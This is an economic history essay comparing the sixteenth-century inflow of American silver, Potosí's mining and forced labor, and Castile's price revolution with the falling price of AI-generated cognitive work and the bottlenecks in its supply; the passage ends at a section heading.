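# New World Silver and the Falling Cost of Cognitive Work: What the Comparison Teaches

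## The silver inflow and the falling cost of cognitive work: what is being compared

From the early sixteenth century, mines in Spanish America sent silver to Europe and Asia in larger amounts than any earlier economy had handled. *The Fruits of El Dorado* (Abad and Palma, 2021) estimates that those mines produced between 85,000 and 150,000 metric tons from 1500 to 1800. Most of the metal went first to Spain. Spain's economy boomed for much of the sixteenth century and its prices rose faster than its neighbors', but by the eighteenth century it had fallen well behind them.

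Cognitive work has become cheap in the 2020s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI systems that write, program, analyze and advise, and the price of work of a given quality drops steeply every year. Automated cognitive labor means such work done by AI systems instead of people. As with New World silver, something scarce that nearly everyone wanted became plentiful, and some countries and people got it before others. How far the comparison holds depends on how silver produced its effects and on what exactly AI has made cheap.

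### Silver in Europe before and after 1492

Fifteenth-century Europe was short of coin. Merchants sent gold and silver east to pay for spices, silks and gems, and European mines could not make up the loss. Venice alone shipped bullion worth about 300,000 ducats a year to Alexandria. The mint at Ghent had stopped coining by 1392, the one at Bruges stopped in 1402, and Durham's stayed shut from 1394 to 1412. Historians call the shortage the Great Bullion Famine and date its worst years to 1457–1464. People bartered or paid in pepper, and many blamed hoarders. New mines in central Europe and African gold bought by the Portuguese brought some relief before any American metal arrived. The shortage also gave explorers a reason to look for more precious metal, and Columbus's diary mentions gold sixty-five times.

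The conquests followed within a generation. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 and Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler in 1532. The first cargoes were plunder and Caribbean gold. Silver became the main cargo in the 1540s, when Spaniards opened the mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and Zacatecas, in Mexico.

Private entrepreneurs ran the mines. They had to bring their silver to a royal treasury office, where officials collected the crown's tax and sent the rest for minting. The tax, known as the royal fifth, was at most a fifth of the metal. Mexican silver then went overland to the port of Veracruz. Peruvian silver traveled up the Pacific coast to Panama, crossed the isthmus by mule and met the convoys in the Caribbean. The convoys sailed for Seville, the only Spanish port legally allowed to receive them. Most of the silver they carried belonged to merchants, as payment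 for European goods or as profits being sent home, and a smaller part was the king's tax. According to Abad and Palma, at least half of American output reached Spain in this way. The remainder stayed in the Americas or crossed the Pacific to Manila and went on to China. Smugglers also moved an unknown amount, which is one reason estimates of the flow differ.

Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022), in *American treasure and the decline of Spain*, set the flow beside the stock that existed when it began:

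| | Silver, tons | Gold, as tons of silver of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, 1492 | 3,600 | 3,267 |
| European stock, 1492 | 828 | 751 |
| Imports to Europe, sixteenth century | 7,500 | 1,659 |
| Imports to Europe, seventeenth century | 26,168 | 2,212 |
| Imports to Europe, eighteenth century | 39,157 | 21,000 |

Silver imports over the three centuries add up to 72,825 tons (the total printed in the paper is 1,000 tons too high). Gold mattered much less than silver until the eighteenth century, when Brazil began sending it to Portugal.

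In the sixteenth century, Europe imported nine times the silver it had held in 1492, and by 1700 total imports had reached about forty times the 1492 stock. If all this silver had stayed in Europe, the stock would have grown by only about 2.3 percent a year in the sixteenth century and 1.4 percent in the seventeenth, leaving aside Europe's own mines. Much of it did not stay, so the true rates were probably lower. Imports picked up only after about 1530. For Spain, the flow was large but not overwhelming. Abad and Palma estimate that American output of precious metals equaled a roughly constant 6 percent of Spain's national income, and not all of that output reached Spain.

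The coin then left Spain. High Spanish prices drew in imports and discouraged exports, so Spaniards paid the difference in silver. The crown also spent heavily on armies and diplomacy in Italy and Flanders. Economic historians therefore call Spain the first receiver, and call countries such as England, which got American silver through trade or Spanish spending, second receivers.

### Two prices for AI

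AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word on average, and quote prices per million tokens. The price today of work at last year's standard is very different from the price of using the best model on sale.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, measures the first price. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems, here in mathematics, science and games of skill). That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, an OpenAI model could answer three quarters of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest when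 a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. They estimate that the overall price decline was four times as fast as for DNA sequencing and six times as fast as for computing power, but warn that benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in the market.

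Other methods give slower declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stiffer competition.

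Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, at constant quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. This is much less than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline. Part of the gap probably arises because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's data cover a much wider range of sellers. The choice of tests also matters. When Zhu excluded benchmarks with signs of contamination (test questions that may have leaked into the models' training data), the index fell by 0.49 log points a year.

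All these figures are also prices charged, not costs of production. In a comment beneath Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price is a subsidy to users. This objection casts more doubt on the exact rate of decline than on its direction, because Gundlach and colleagues also find a steep decline among open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can run these models, and competition keeps their prices close to cost.

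The second price has behaved differently. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted them into three tiers and fitted to each a curve of steady exponential decline,

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−λt), with a half-life of ln 2 / λ,

where P is the price per million input tokens, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. For flagship models the fitted half-life was 3.59 years, and the curve accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in prices, so there was hardly a trend at all.

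This evidence is weaker than it looks. Du counted a model as a flagship only if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a top model priced at $5 or less drops out of the tier instead of pulling its trend down. List prices for leading models provide a check. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 cost $5, according to the price list in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), and *AusClinBench* (2026) gives about $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without separating input from output. On these rough figures, the price of a top model fell three- to sixfold in three and a half years. A 13-fold annual fall would have compounded to nearly 8,000-fold over the same period. The price of the best models has "fallen little" only relative to that rate, which is the comparison that matters here.

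The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Newer models often generate many tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for all of them. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks has been rising by between 3- and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling. A firm that always wants the best model gets better work than it did a year ago, but may well pay more for it.

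The two prices are often only months apart. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens, with GPT-5.5, a $5 flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. The cheaper model won on nine of 23 benchmarks and lost on 14, and it was much worse at recalling details from long documents. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) assume that the computing cost of a fixed job will keep falling at least fourfold a year. A job costing $1 billion now would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They expect the cognitive work of today's systems to become a commodity, but they name two things that could hold this back. Much useful work may require ever larger models, and tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, scarce inputs that limit what abundant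 cognitive work can do.

Silver had no such differences in quality. An ounce of refined silver from Potosí was as good as an ounce from Saxony, and a newly opened mine did not make the metal from older ones obsolete. With AI, the work that becomes abundant first is the kind that was impressive a year or two ago, while the newest capability stays expensive and its sellers can earn a premium.

### Money and a factor of production

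The larger difference is that silver is durable, while cognitive work is a service that the buyer uses up in production. Each fleet added to the silver that earlier fleets had brought, and a coin that left Seville for Antwerp could circulate for decades. Du points out that a buyer cannot store or resell tokens. The results of the work may last, as a computer program or a mathematical proof does, but a firm that wants analysis next year has to buy it then, from someone who still has the chips and electricity to supply it.

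Silver also served as money. In early modern Europe the unit of account, in which people stated prices, was ultimately a weight of precious metal. If there is more silver and no more wheat, each bushel tends to cost more silver, which is roughly the quantity theory of money. Automated cognitive labor is a factor of production, something people use to make goods and services, like land, machines or human labor. More of it can mean more software, more designs and more legal advice. It first changes relative prices, making cognitive work cheaper compared with plumbing, housing or electricity. This doesn't require the price level, the average price of goods in money, to rise, and cheaper inputs tend if anything to lower it.

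The contrast needs a qualification, because the inflow of silver did more than raise prices. After a century of shortage, extra coin made trade easier, and Abad and Palma report that real output in western Europe rose along with prices when American mines produced more. For Spain, the silver was also a windfall of real income. A ton of it did little to increase the world's supply of cloth, but it let Spaniards buy cloth that Flemish weavers had made. Some of silver's effects came from its use as money and others from this windfall, and a cheap factor of production might reproduce only the second kind.

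To tell such effects apart, we have to separate nominal from real values. A nominal value is a sum of money, and a real value is what that money buys. Suppose a mason earns ten coins a day and a loaf of bread costs two, so a day's work buys five loaves. If the price of bread then doubles and the wage rises to fifteen coins, the nominal wage has risen by half, but a day's work now buys only three and three-quarter loaves, so the real wage has fallen by a quarter.

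Rulers also sometimes reduced the silver in their coins, which raised prices in coin without any new metal arriving. Charotti and colleagues therefore convert prices into silver before comparing countries. AI prices need a similar correction in the opposite direction, because a token bought in 2026 comes from a better model than one bought in 2024, as if a coin had gained silver. In Zhu's figures, the posted price of an unchanged model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, against 0.73 after adjusting for quality. General inflation of a few percent a year is small next to the quality-adjusted decline, so that decline is nearly the same in dollars as in real terms.

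### Two related comparisons

Other writers have compared AI to the same period of history for different purposes. In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, a *New York Times* column, Douthat (2026) likens AI to a newly found continent whose extent nobody knows. Europeans in 1500 depended on reports from adventurers, who had good reason to exaggerate because stories of riches paid for the next voyage. Douthat sees the public as similarly dependent on the AI industry. In his analogy, some people expect AI to amount to a few interesting islands, some expect new empires, and some expect the Fountain of Youth. The middle view turned out to be right about the Americas, but Douthat does not infer that it will be right about AI, which he says is moving much faster. He is writing about judgment under uncertainty and makes no claim about silver, prices or wages.

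Rao's *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026) draws a comparison closer to bullion. Mercantilists thought of wealth as a fixed stock of land and precious metal, so one nation's gain had to be another's loss. Rao argues that people anxious about AI make the same mistake when they treat intelligence as a fixed stock in a limited number of heads, for nations and firms to hoard. The essay offers farming as a counterexample, since most people once grew food, few now do, and the rest eat better than their ancestors did. Likewise, Rao argues, most people could come to consume intelligence without producing much of it.

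Rao describes an outlook and does not predict inflation or a Spanish-style decline. The distinction between a hoard and a productive input is sound, and it also separates silver from cognitive work. The farming example is less convincing. The change took centuries, and although it shows that people can find other work after the cost of food falls sharply, it does not show how those who had to move fared in the meantime or who owned the land.

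### When a mechanism transfers

Unlike either essay, a comparison of economic effects needs a rule for deciding which parts of the history apply to AI, because almost any outcome in three centuries of Spanish history will resemble something in the present. The rule is that a mechanism transfers if the conditions that made it work for silver also hold for AI. Applying it means stating the chain of causes, checking the historical evidence that the chain operated, listing the conditions it depended on, and looking for those conditions today.

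Silver could raise the price level because people stated prices in silver and its quantity grew faster than the quantity of goods. Nobody states prices in tokens, so a growing supply of tokens cannot cause inflation in the same way. Prices might still rise during an AI boom, for instance because data centers bid up the cost of electricity, but that would be a different mechanism with its own conditions.

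The comparison is harder to settle for political power. A crown with its own income from the mines had less need to bargain with taxpayers, and some writers fear that AI will bring a parallel "intelligence curse". This effect depends on how much income the state receives without its people's cooperation, not on the unit of account, and we don't yet know how much that will be with AI.

An effect can also depend on how fast the change happens. Europe's stock of silver grew by at most a couple of percent a year over two centuries, and some of the effects depended on wages, rents or contracts that adjusted slowly. By the most cautious quality-adjusted estimate, the price of cognitive work done by AI halves every year, which leaves far less time for adjustment. An effect that was temporary with silver could therefore be much sharper with AI, or end before it has done much.

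## Potosí: how silver became cheap and who earned from it

Silver became cheap because a few American mines could produce it for much less than people would pay. The richest was Potosí, where an Andean prospector named Diego Huallpa apparently found silver in 1545 on a mountain nearly 4,800 meters high. Nobody had lived on the slope below. By 1592, when output peaked, nearly 100,000 people lived there, according to Lane's *Potosí*. Irigoin (2020), in *The rise and decline of the global silver standard*, credits Potosí with at least half of the world's silver during the seventeenth century.

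### From wind furnaces to mercury

The first ores were easy to work. They lay near the surface, and the best were about half silver by weight. Indigenous smelters melted them in *guairas*, furnaces that burned llama dung and drew their draft from the evening wind. Indigenous workers dug part of the mines with their own tools and at their own expense, smelted the ore, and sold the silver in local markets, an arrangement that *Dynamics of Continuity and Change* (Barragán Romano, 2016) likens to sharecropping. Women took part in the early mining and in the ore trade (Barragán Romano, 2019, *Women in the Silver Mines of Potosí*).

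By the 1560s the rich ore was running out. The rock further down held plenty of silver, but it was often mixed with zinc, lead or tin, and the wind furnaces could not smelt it effectively. Refiners at Pachuca, in Mexico, had solved this problem in the 1550s with amalgamation, which uses mercury to bind the silver and leave most of the rock behind. Potosí's refiners adopted the process after 1572. Water-powered hammers crushed the ore to powder. Workers mixed the powder with salt and mercury in large open bins, washed away the waste and collected lumps of amalgam. They then heated the lumps in a vessel like a still, which drove off the mercury and left pure silver. Much of the mercury condensed and could be reused, but the rest escaped into the air and poisoned workers.

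Amalgamation made poor ore worth refining, including ore that miners had thrown away a quarter of a century earlier. But it took far more capital than a wind furnace. Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, had reservoirs and canals built to power the mills, and by the early 1590s more than a hundred mills stood along the main gulch. They all needed mercury, most of which came from Huancavelica, a Peruvian mine that the crown controlled and leased to a guild of refiners. The crown also set the price of the mercury.

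Costs kept falling for another thirty years. The economic historian Dennis Flynn, in *El desarrollo del primer capitalismo a pesar de los metales preciosos* (1984), lists the improvements. Mercury refiners began using Andean grass as fuel in the 1570s, which made mercury much cheaper. In 1587 a process using iron cut mercury losses by 90 percent. A better way of refining mercury, introduced in 1590, led the crown to lower the price of mercury in 1603. At about the same time, new techniques let refiners profit from dark ores they had previously discarded.

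Historians disagree about how much output grew. Flynn writes that it rose eightfold in the decade after amalgamation arrived, while Irigoin writes that the new method and Toledo's labor reforms doubled it within 20 years, to 62 tons a year. The choice of starting point may explain part of the gap, because production had slumped before the reforms. Barragán Romano's series, built from tax records, shows an "astonishing increase" after 1575, which fits better with the larger figure.

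### Drafted and hired workers

Toledo also organized the *mita*, a labor draft modeled on an Inca one. *Colonial Organization of Mine Labour in Charcas (Present-Day Bolivia) and Its Consequences* (Gil Montero and Zagalsky, 2016) explains how it worked. Sixteen highland provinces each had to send between 13 and 17 percent of their taxable men, aged 18 to 50, to Potosí for a year. From 1578 the quota was about 14,000 men, and many brought their families. In any given week a third of the men worked for the mine and mill owners the authorities had assigned them to, while the others were supposed to rest.

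Few drafted men could afford to rest in their weeks off. The authorities set their wages below those of hired workers, and tribute to the crown took almost 90 percent of their income. They also had to help pay royal officials' salaries and buy their own food and candles. So they hired themselves out, which gave the owners a steady supply of "free" labor. By one estimate that Gil Montero and Zagalsky cite, hired workers made up 70 percent of the workforce at the start of the seventeenth century and drafted workers 30 percent. The two groups overlapped, however. Bigelow (2023) finds that many workers moved between free and forced labor, and Barragán Romano treats the draft and hired work as a single system, at least for the eighteenth century.

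The draft badly harmed the men and their villages. Lane writes that many young men were too injured or sick to go home when their year was up. Women and children sorted ore at the mouths of the mines for very little pay. Drafted men could not live on their pay and relied partly on resources from home, so their villages bore much of the cost of the mining. Many people fled to provinces exempt from the draft or moved where no official had registered them. By the end of the seventeenth century, no more than 4,000 men a year were arriving.

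Contemporaries understood that low pay was keeping the mines going. In the 1690s Matías Lagunez, a royal prosecutor in Lima, argued that the industry could not survive if it had to pay drafted workers as much as hired ones. A 1697 decree ordered equal wages for both groups, but the mine owners, the archbishop of La Plata and some royal officials rejected it. Skilled hired workers did better. Those who had learned amalgamation at Potosí could earn higher wages at newer mines such as Oruro.

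Abad and Palma compare each year's silver output with the following year's wages and prices in Mexico City and Lima, both away from the mines. Up to 1697, when Mexican output was 10 percent higher, unskilled wages in Mexico City were about 4 percent higher and prices 2.4 percent higher. For the same increase in Peruvian output, wages in Lima were 2.8 percent higher and prices 1.3 percent higher. These are only correlations, but unskilled workers in both capitals seem to have gained somewhat from a mining boom. Abad and Palma think the response was weaker in Peru because so much of its labor was forced. Wages were also low to begin with. Allen, Murphy and Schneider (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of the Divergence in the Americas*, find that for much of the colonial period real wages in Latin America were far below those in North America.

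### Flynn's argument: a price falling toward cost

A mine makes an unusual profit as long as an ounce of silver buys more than it costs to produce. Flynn argues that this gap closed because silver's purchasing power fell and its production cost rose. As miners exhausted the best veins and dug deeper, each ounce took more labor and materials. At first, one worker could bring out three quintals of ore a day (a quintal is about 46 kilograms). By 1594, two workers together brought out only half a quintal to one quintal a day, so ore per worker had fallen by a factor of six to twelve. New methods offset part of this decline.

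Meanwhile the world's stock of silver grew faster than the demand for it, and an ounce bought less. According to *American Treasure and the Price Revolution in Spain, 1501-1650*, Spanish prices measured in silver rose 3.47-fold between 1511–15 and 1646–50, so a given weight of silver ended up buying 29 percent of what it had before. In Flynn's account the fall had to stop when silver was worth only what it cost to produce, because no mine can sell below cost for long. He thinks this ended the century of rising prices.

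High-cost mines should have run into trouble first. The crown should have suffered as well, because what its silver could buy was

purchasing power of the crown's silver = quantity received × what each ounce buys.

During the sixteenth century, the quantity of silver grew fast enough to more than make up for its falling value. In the seventeenth, Flynn argues, the crown received less silver and each ounce bought less, just as armies were becoming more expensive.

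There is good evidence that profits at Potosí shrank. In the seventeenth century, many mine owners took cash payments instead of their quota of drafted workers because the cash was worth more to them than the silver those workers could mine. They would have had little reason to do this if mining had still been very profitable.

The effect on European mines is harder to establish. Irigoin reports that in the 1540s, mines in Saxony, Bohemia, Hungary and neighboring regions produced 52 to 55 tons a year, six times as much as was then reaching Seville from America. By the 1560s the two flows were about equal, and later European output stagnated or declined while large amounts of American silver arrived. This fits Flynn's argument, but lecture slides from the University of Toronto date the European peak to the late 1530s, several years before silver was found at Potosí. Linsboth, in *The land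 of silver and coins*, attributes the crisis at Schwaz, in the Tyrol, to exhausted ore, war and epidemics. Traders there had sold silver that miners had yet to dig up, and by the middle of the century they could not always deliver it. The size of the decline is also disputed. Nef, in *Silver Production in Central Europe, 1450–1618*, argues that the figures historians had relied on for sixty years gave a false impression of it.

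Some of this is compatible with Flynn. Linsboth also mentions rising prices as a cause of Schwaz's troubles, and a general rise in prices is a fall in the value of silver. American silver probably hastened a decline that had begun for local reasons and made recovery less likely.

Governments could also keep an unprofitable mine open. *Mining, Money and Markets in the Early Modern Atlantic* (Pieper, de Lozanne Jefferies and Denzel, 2019) introduces research on Spain's own precious-metal mines, which lost money between the 1590s and the 1640s. The crown kept investing in them because it thought depending on American silver was too risky. Silver output in the Americas also continued to grow even though silver was cheap. Irigoin finds that it doubled between 1710 and 1770, helped by lower taxes and cheaper mercury.

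### Who kept the profits

When ore was smelted in wind furnaces, the indigenous people who dug and smelted it kept much of the gain. Amalgamation shifted that gain to mine and mill owners, who had the capital and received both the mercury and the drafted workers. Economists call this kind of income rent. It is income beyond what is needed to keep a resource in use, and the owner earns it because the resource is scarce or controlled. According to Flynn, workers were so scarce during the boom that an owner could make more by selling the right to drafted men than by mining. When villages later sent money in place of men, owners were supposed to hire substitutes with it, but often kept it.

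Merchants earned their share by turning raw silver into coin. Mexican mine owners complained that they charged too much, but one of the studies that Pieper and colleagues present finds that the merchants' premium was within the usual range for such services. At Potosí, some merchants made more by having the coins debased. Irigoin writes that mint officials reduced the silver in the coins by between 15 and 50 percent between 1620 and 1650, until the crown had the officials responsible and some large silver merchants executed in public. In the eighteenth century, workers won back part of the rent. Self-employed miners called *kajchas*, whom the owners regarded as thieves, entered the mines at weekends and ground the ore in their own simple mills.

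The main dispute is over how much the crown kept. Flynn argues that it took most of the profits. He estimates that the crown received about a quarter of registered silver before it reached Spain, through the royal fifth and other charges, and took more through minting fees, taxes on trade and seizures. Abad and Palma conclude that local elites benefited most. Irigoin points out that private owners held more than 80 percent of the silver on the Atlantic fleets, and that the crown supported the industry by selling it mercury below the market price. Flynn, however, says that the crown set the mercury price to make a profit and that miners protested.

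These claims conflict less than they seem to. Most private silver went to pay for labor, supplies and imported goods, so owning silver was not the same as profiting from it. Suppose a mine produced 100 ounces, with 60 going to costs and 25 to the crown. The owner would hold 75 ounces after tax but keep only 15 as profit, while the crown would take 25 of the 40 ounces left after costs. Similarly, the price of mercury could be well above its production cost and still below what desperate refiners would have paid at auction. Irigoin's description also suits the later period better, since mine owners petitioned for cheaper mercury in 1709–10 and the crown made large price cuts in 1767 and 1777. But settling the matter would require the actual costs, and Flynn noted in 1984 that nobody had yet tried to calculate the mines' profits.

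### Bottlenecks in the supply of AI

At Potosí, people who controlled mercury or labor could profit even as silver lost value. The same should happen with AI if competition keeps pushing the price of cognitive work toward its cost. Sellers of that work would earn little, and income would move to the owners of the bottlenecks.

So far the largest AI developers have high revenues without matching profits. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). Some of its spending went into developing future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its present ones below cost. But investors are covering part of the cost, as Lehr objected. Andean villages also covered part of the cost of Potosí's silver, but unlike OpenAI's investors,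 they had no choice.

Investors evidently expect developers to earn a lot eventually. They valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). They may be right if the premium for having the newest model lasts. However, a share price is a forecast, while the money going to suppliers of inputs is already visible.

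Memory chips are the best example. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and orders for AI now take up about half of the world's available memory capacity. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 percent in 2026, and shipments of phones and personal computers to fall by about 14 percent, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026). The industry sold 533 million phones for less than $200 each in 2025, and IDC expects it to sell about 180 million in 2027. People who never use AI are therefore paying for its growth when they replace a phone. Production costs are unlikely to have risen that much in one year, so a good part of the increase is probably rent.

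The figures for processors and data centers measure what buyers spend and are a weaker guide to what sellers keep. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the plans Fortune listed in October 2026 total as much as $740 billion for that year, some of it borrowed. Not all of this spending is for AI.

Electricity may be the hardest bottleneck to remove, although the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Few places can supply that much power, and many towns don't want to. In November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire,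 2026). Opponents' concerns included utility bills. Each new restriction makes the sites that already have power and permission more valuable.

### Does use grow faster than the price falls?

Like the Spanish crown, suppliers of a product that is getting cheaper earn more only if the quantity sold grows faster than the price falls, because their income is price times quantity.

For AI it has done so. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier. If the price of work of a given quality halved over the year, as Zhu estimates, customers must have bought about six times as much of it. If the price fell 13-fold, as Roodman and Bye found, they bought nearly 40 times as much. Estimates of supply provide a rough check. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold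 in the year to mid-2026. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much each year. Multiplying the two gives about 14 times as much work, which is between the other two figures.

Lower prices were only one cause of this growth. Models also became able to do things that no model on sale could do a year earlier, so the figures do not show how much use would grow if only the price fell. The number of users grew much more slowly than revenue. OpenAI had just over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, an increase of about half, so revenue per user roughly doubled.

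Spending may not keep growing at this pace. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months at one company don't establish a trend, especially when customers can switch to a competitor. If spending leveled off while prices kept falling, developers would be in the position of the Spanish crown in the seventeenth century, and would have to pay for chips and buildings they had ordered when spending was still growing.

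The comparison with silver does not hold for production costs. Potosí's refiners kept improving their methods, but the mountain's ore got poorer every decade. Lane describes how the deeper mines of the eighteenth century flooded, caved in and became ever more expensive to work. Nothing similar is pushing up the cost of a fixed piece of cognitive work, since an algorithm does not wear out and chip makers can build more factories. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but no silver mine ever expanded 2.5-fold a year for long.

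Flynn's conclusion changes when applied to AI, because the cost of production keeps falling. Silver's value could fall only to the cost of mining it, where it settled. AI prices have no such fixed floor, and a developer that has just matched its competitors' costs may be too expensive again within months. The owners of AI's bottlenecks are also less secure than the crown was with its mercury. High memory prices encourage manufacturers to build more capacity, which should then reduce the rent. Sites with a large supply of electricity may keep their value longer, because neighbors can vote against a new site however much money is available to build it.

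## Castile's prices, 1501–1650: more money and dearer goods

In 1556, only eleven years after the silver find at Potosí, a Spanish cleric of the School of Salamanca connected Spain's higher prices to its more plentiful silver. Martín de Azpilcueta wrote that goods and labor had cost far less in Spain when money was scarce than they did after the discovery of the Indies. The French philosopher Jean Bodin made the more famous version of this argument in 1568. Jean de Malestroit, a royal councilor, had argued two years earlier that French prices had risen because rulers had debased the coinage, and Bodin answered that the main cause was silver from Spanish America.

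Nobody had the figures to test this properly until 1934, when the American economic historian Earl Hamilton published *American Treasure and the Price Revolution in Spain, 1501–1650*. The Price Revolution is historians' name for the long European inflation from about 1520 to about 1650. Hamilton and his wife spent 30,750 hours collecting and processing data from manuscripts. John Munro writes in *Hamilton and the Price Revolution* that their work produced the first reliable annual figures for both treasure imports and Spanish prices.

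Silver imports and prices rose together for much of the sixteenth century. Imports at Seville averaged about 19 tons a year in 1546–50 and peaked at about 273 tons a year in 1591–95. Prices measured in silver were 3.2 times as high at the end of the century as in 1511–15. Hamilton thought the match proved "beyond question" that American mines were the principal cause of the rise in prices. He gave American treasure the leading role only from about 1535 to 1600 and named other causes for the start and end of the inflation, though later critics often read him as saying that treasure was the only cause.

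Hamilton's proof had a flaw. He compared prices with each period's imports, judging the match by eye from a chart. But the quantity theory is about the whole stock of money, as the historian Ingrid Hammarström pointed out, and the stock can keep growing even when imports fall from one year to the next. Hamilton could not have worked out the stock because he had no data on the silver that left Spain.

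### The equation of exchange

Economists usually discuss the question with the equation of exchange:

M × V = P × Y

M is the stock of money, here the gold and silver coin in Spain, measured by its value in tons of silver. V is velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average coin on newly produced goods and services. P is the price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services the country produces in a year. Both sides measure the same total spending, so the equation is true by definition. If M grows while V and Y change little, P must rise roughly in proportion. The quantity theory adds that the growth of money causes the rise.

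Chen, Palma and Ward (2021) estimate the missing series for M in *Reconstruction of the Spanish money supply, 1492–1810*. They start with 396 tons in 1492, the midpoint between a low and a high estimate. For each year they add the metal that reached Spain, after deducting what stayed in the Americas, crossed the Pacific or sank on the way. They subtract the metal that left the country and 0.24 percent of the stock for wear. In normal years, about 91 percent of the American metal that arrived went abroad again, but the stock still grew to around 6,400 tons by 1810. They put the increase at nearly 16-fold, or at least tenfold after allowing for the poor quality of some of the data.

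The table gives the change in each term as a multiple of its level at the start of the period.

| Period | Prices in silver (P) | Money (M) | Velocity (V) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1492–1650 | 3.87 | 7.09 | 0.76 | 1.38 |
| 1651–1750 | 0.65 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 1751–1810 | 1.94 | 1.42 | 1.89 | 1.38 |
| 1492–1810 | 4.95 | 15.67 | 0.89 | 2.80 |

For the whole period, the equation gives

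P = M × V / Y = 15.67 × 0.89 / 2.80 ≈ 4.98,

which matches the measured 4.95 apart from rounding. On its own, the growth of money would have raised prices almost sixteenfold. Prices rose only fivefold, mainly because Spain produced 2.8 times as much and needed more coin to trade it.

Chen and colleagues say that money accounts for 70 percent of the rise in prices, output for 26 percent and velocity for 3 percent. They take the logarithm of each change, ignore its sign, and divide it by the sum of all three. The percentages therefore measure how much each term moved, not how much it raised prices, since growing output held prices down. For 1492–1650, the years of the Price Revolution, money's share is 76 percent.

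The table also shows that prices did not always rise with the money stock. In the century after 1650, Spain's money stock grew by 55 percent and prices fell by 35 percent. The fall in V suggests that people held on to their coins longer.

Nobody observed V, however. Chen and colleagues calculate it by dividing total spending by their estimate of M, so any error in those figures carries over into V. Their estimate of M is weakest for the century that matters most, because they know of no source for the outflow of silver before the late sixteenth century. They assume that 91 percent left from the beginning, as was typical in later years. A small error in that figure has a large effect, since Spain would have kept a third more of its American silver if 88 percent had left instead. An error in the starting stock matters less, because the stock would have to be nearly six times their estimate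 before velocity mattered as much as money.

The first half of the seventeenth century is the hardest part to explain. Chen and colleagues estimate that the stock of gold and silver coin grew by about three quarters between 1600 and 1650, but Hamilton's silver prices rose by only 7 percent. Either people spent silver much more slowly, or less of it stayed in Spain than the estimate implies. The copper coinage gives some reason to suspect the second. From 1599 the crown issued pure copper coins, called *vellón*, and after 1617 it minted so many that their value reached about half that of the gold and silver stock. Bad coin tends to drive out good, and Chen and colleagues accept that their margin of error may be too narrow for these years.

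The copper coins lost value much as the quantity theory predicts. Spanish prices rose by about 42 percent in copper money over those fifty years, compared with 7 percent in silver. Hamilton blamed the inflation of these decades more on the copper issues than on the continuing imports of silver.

### How much of the inflation was Spain's own?

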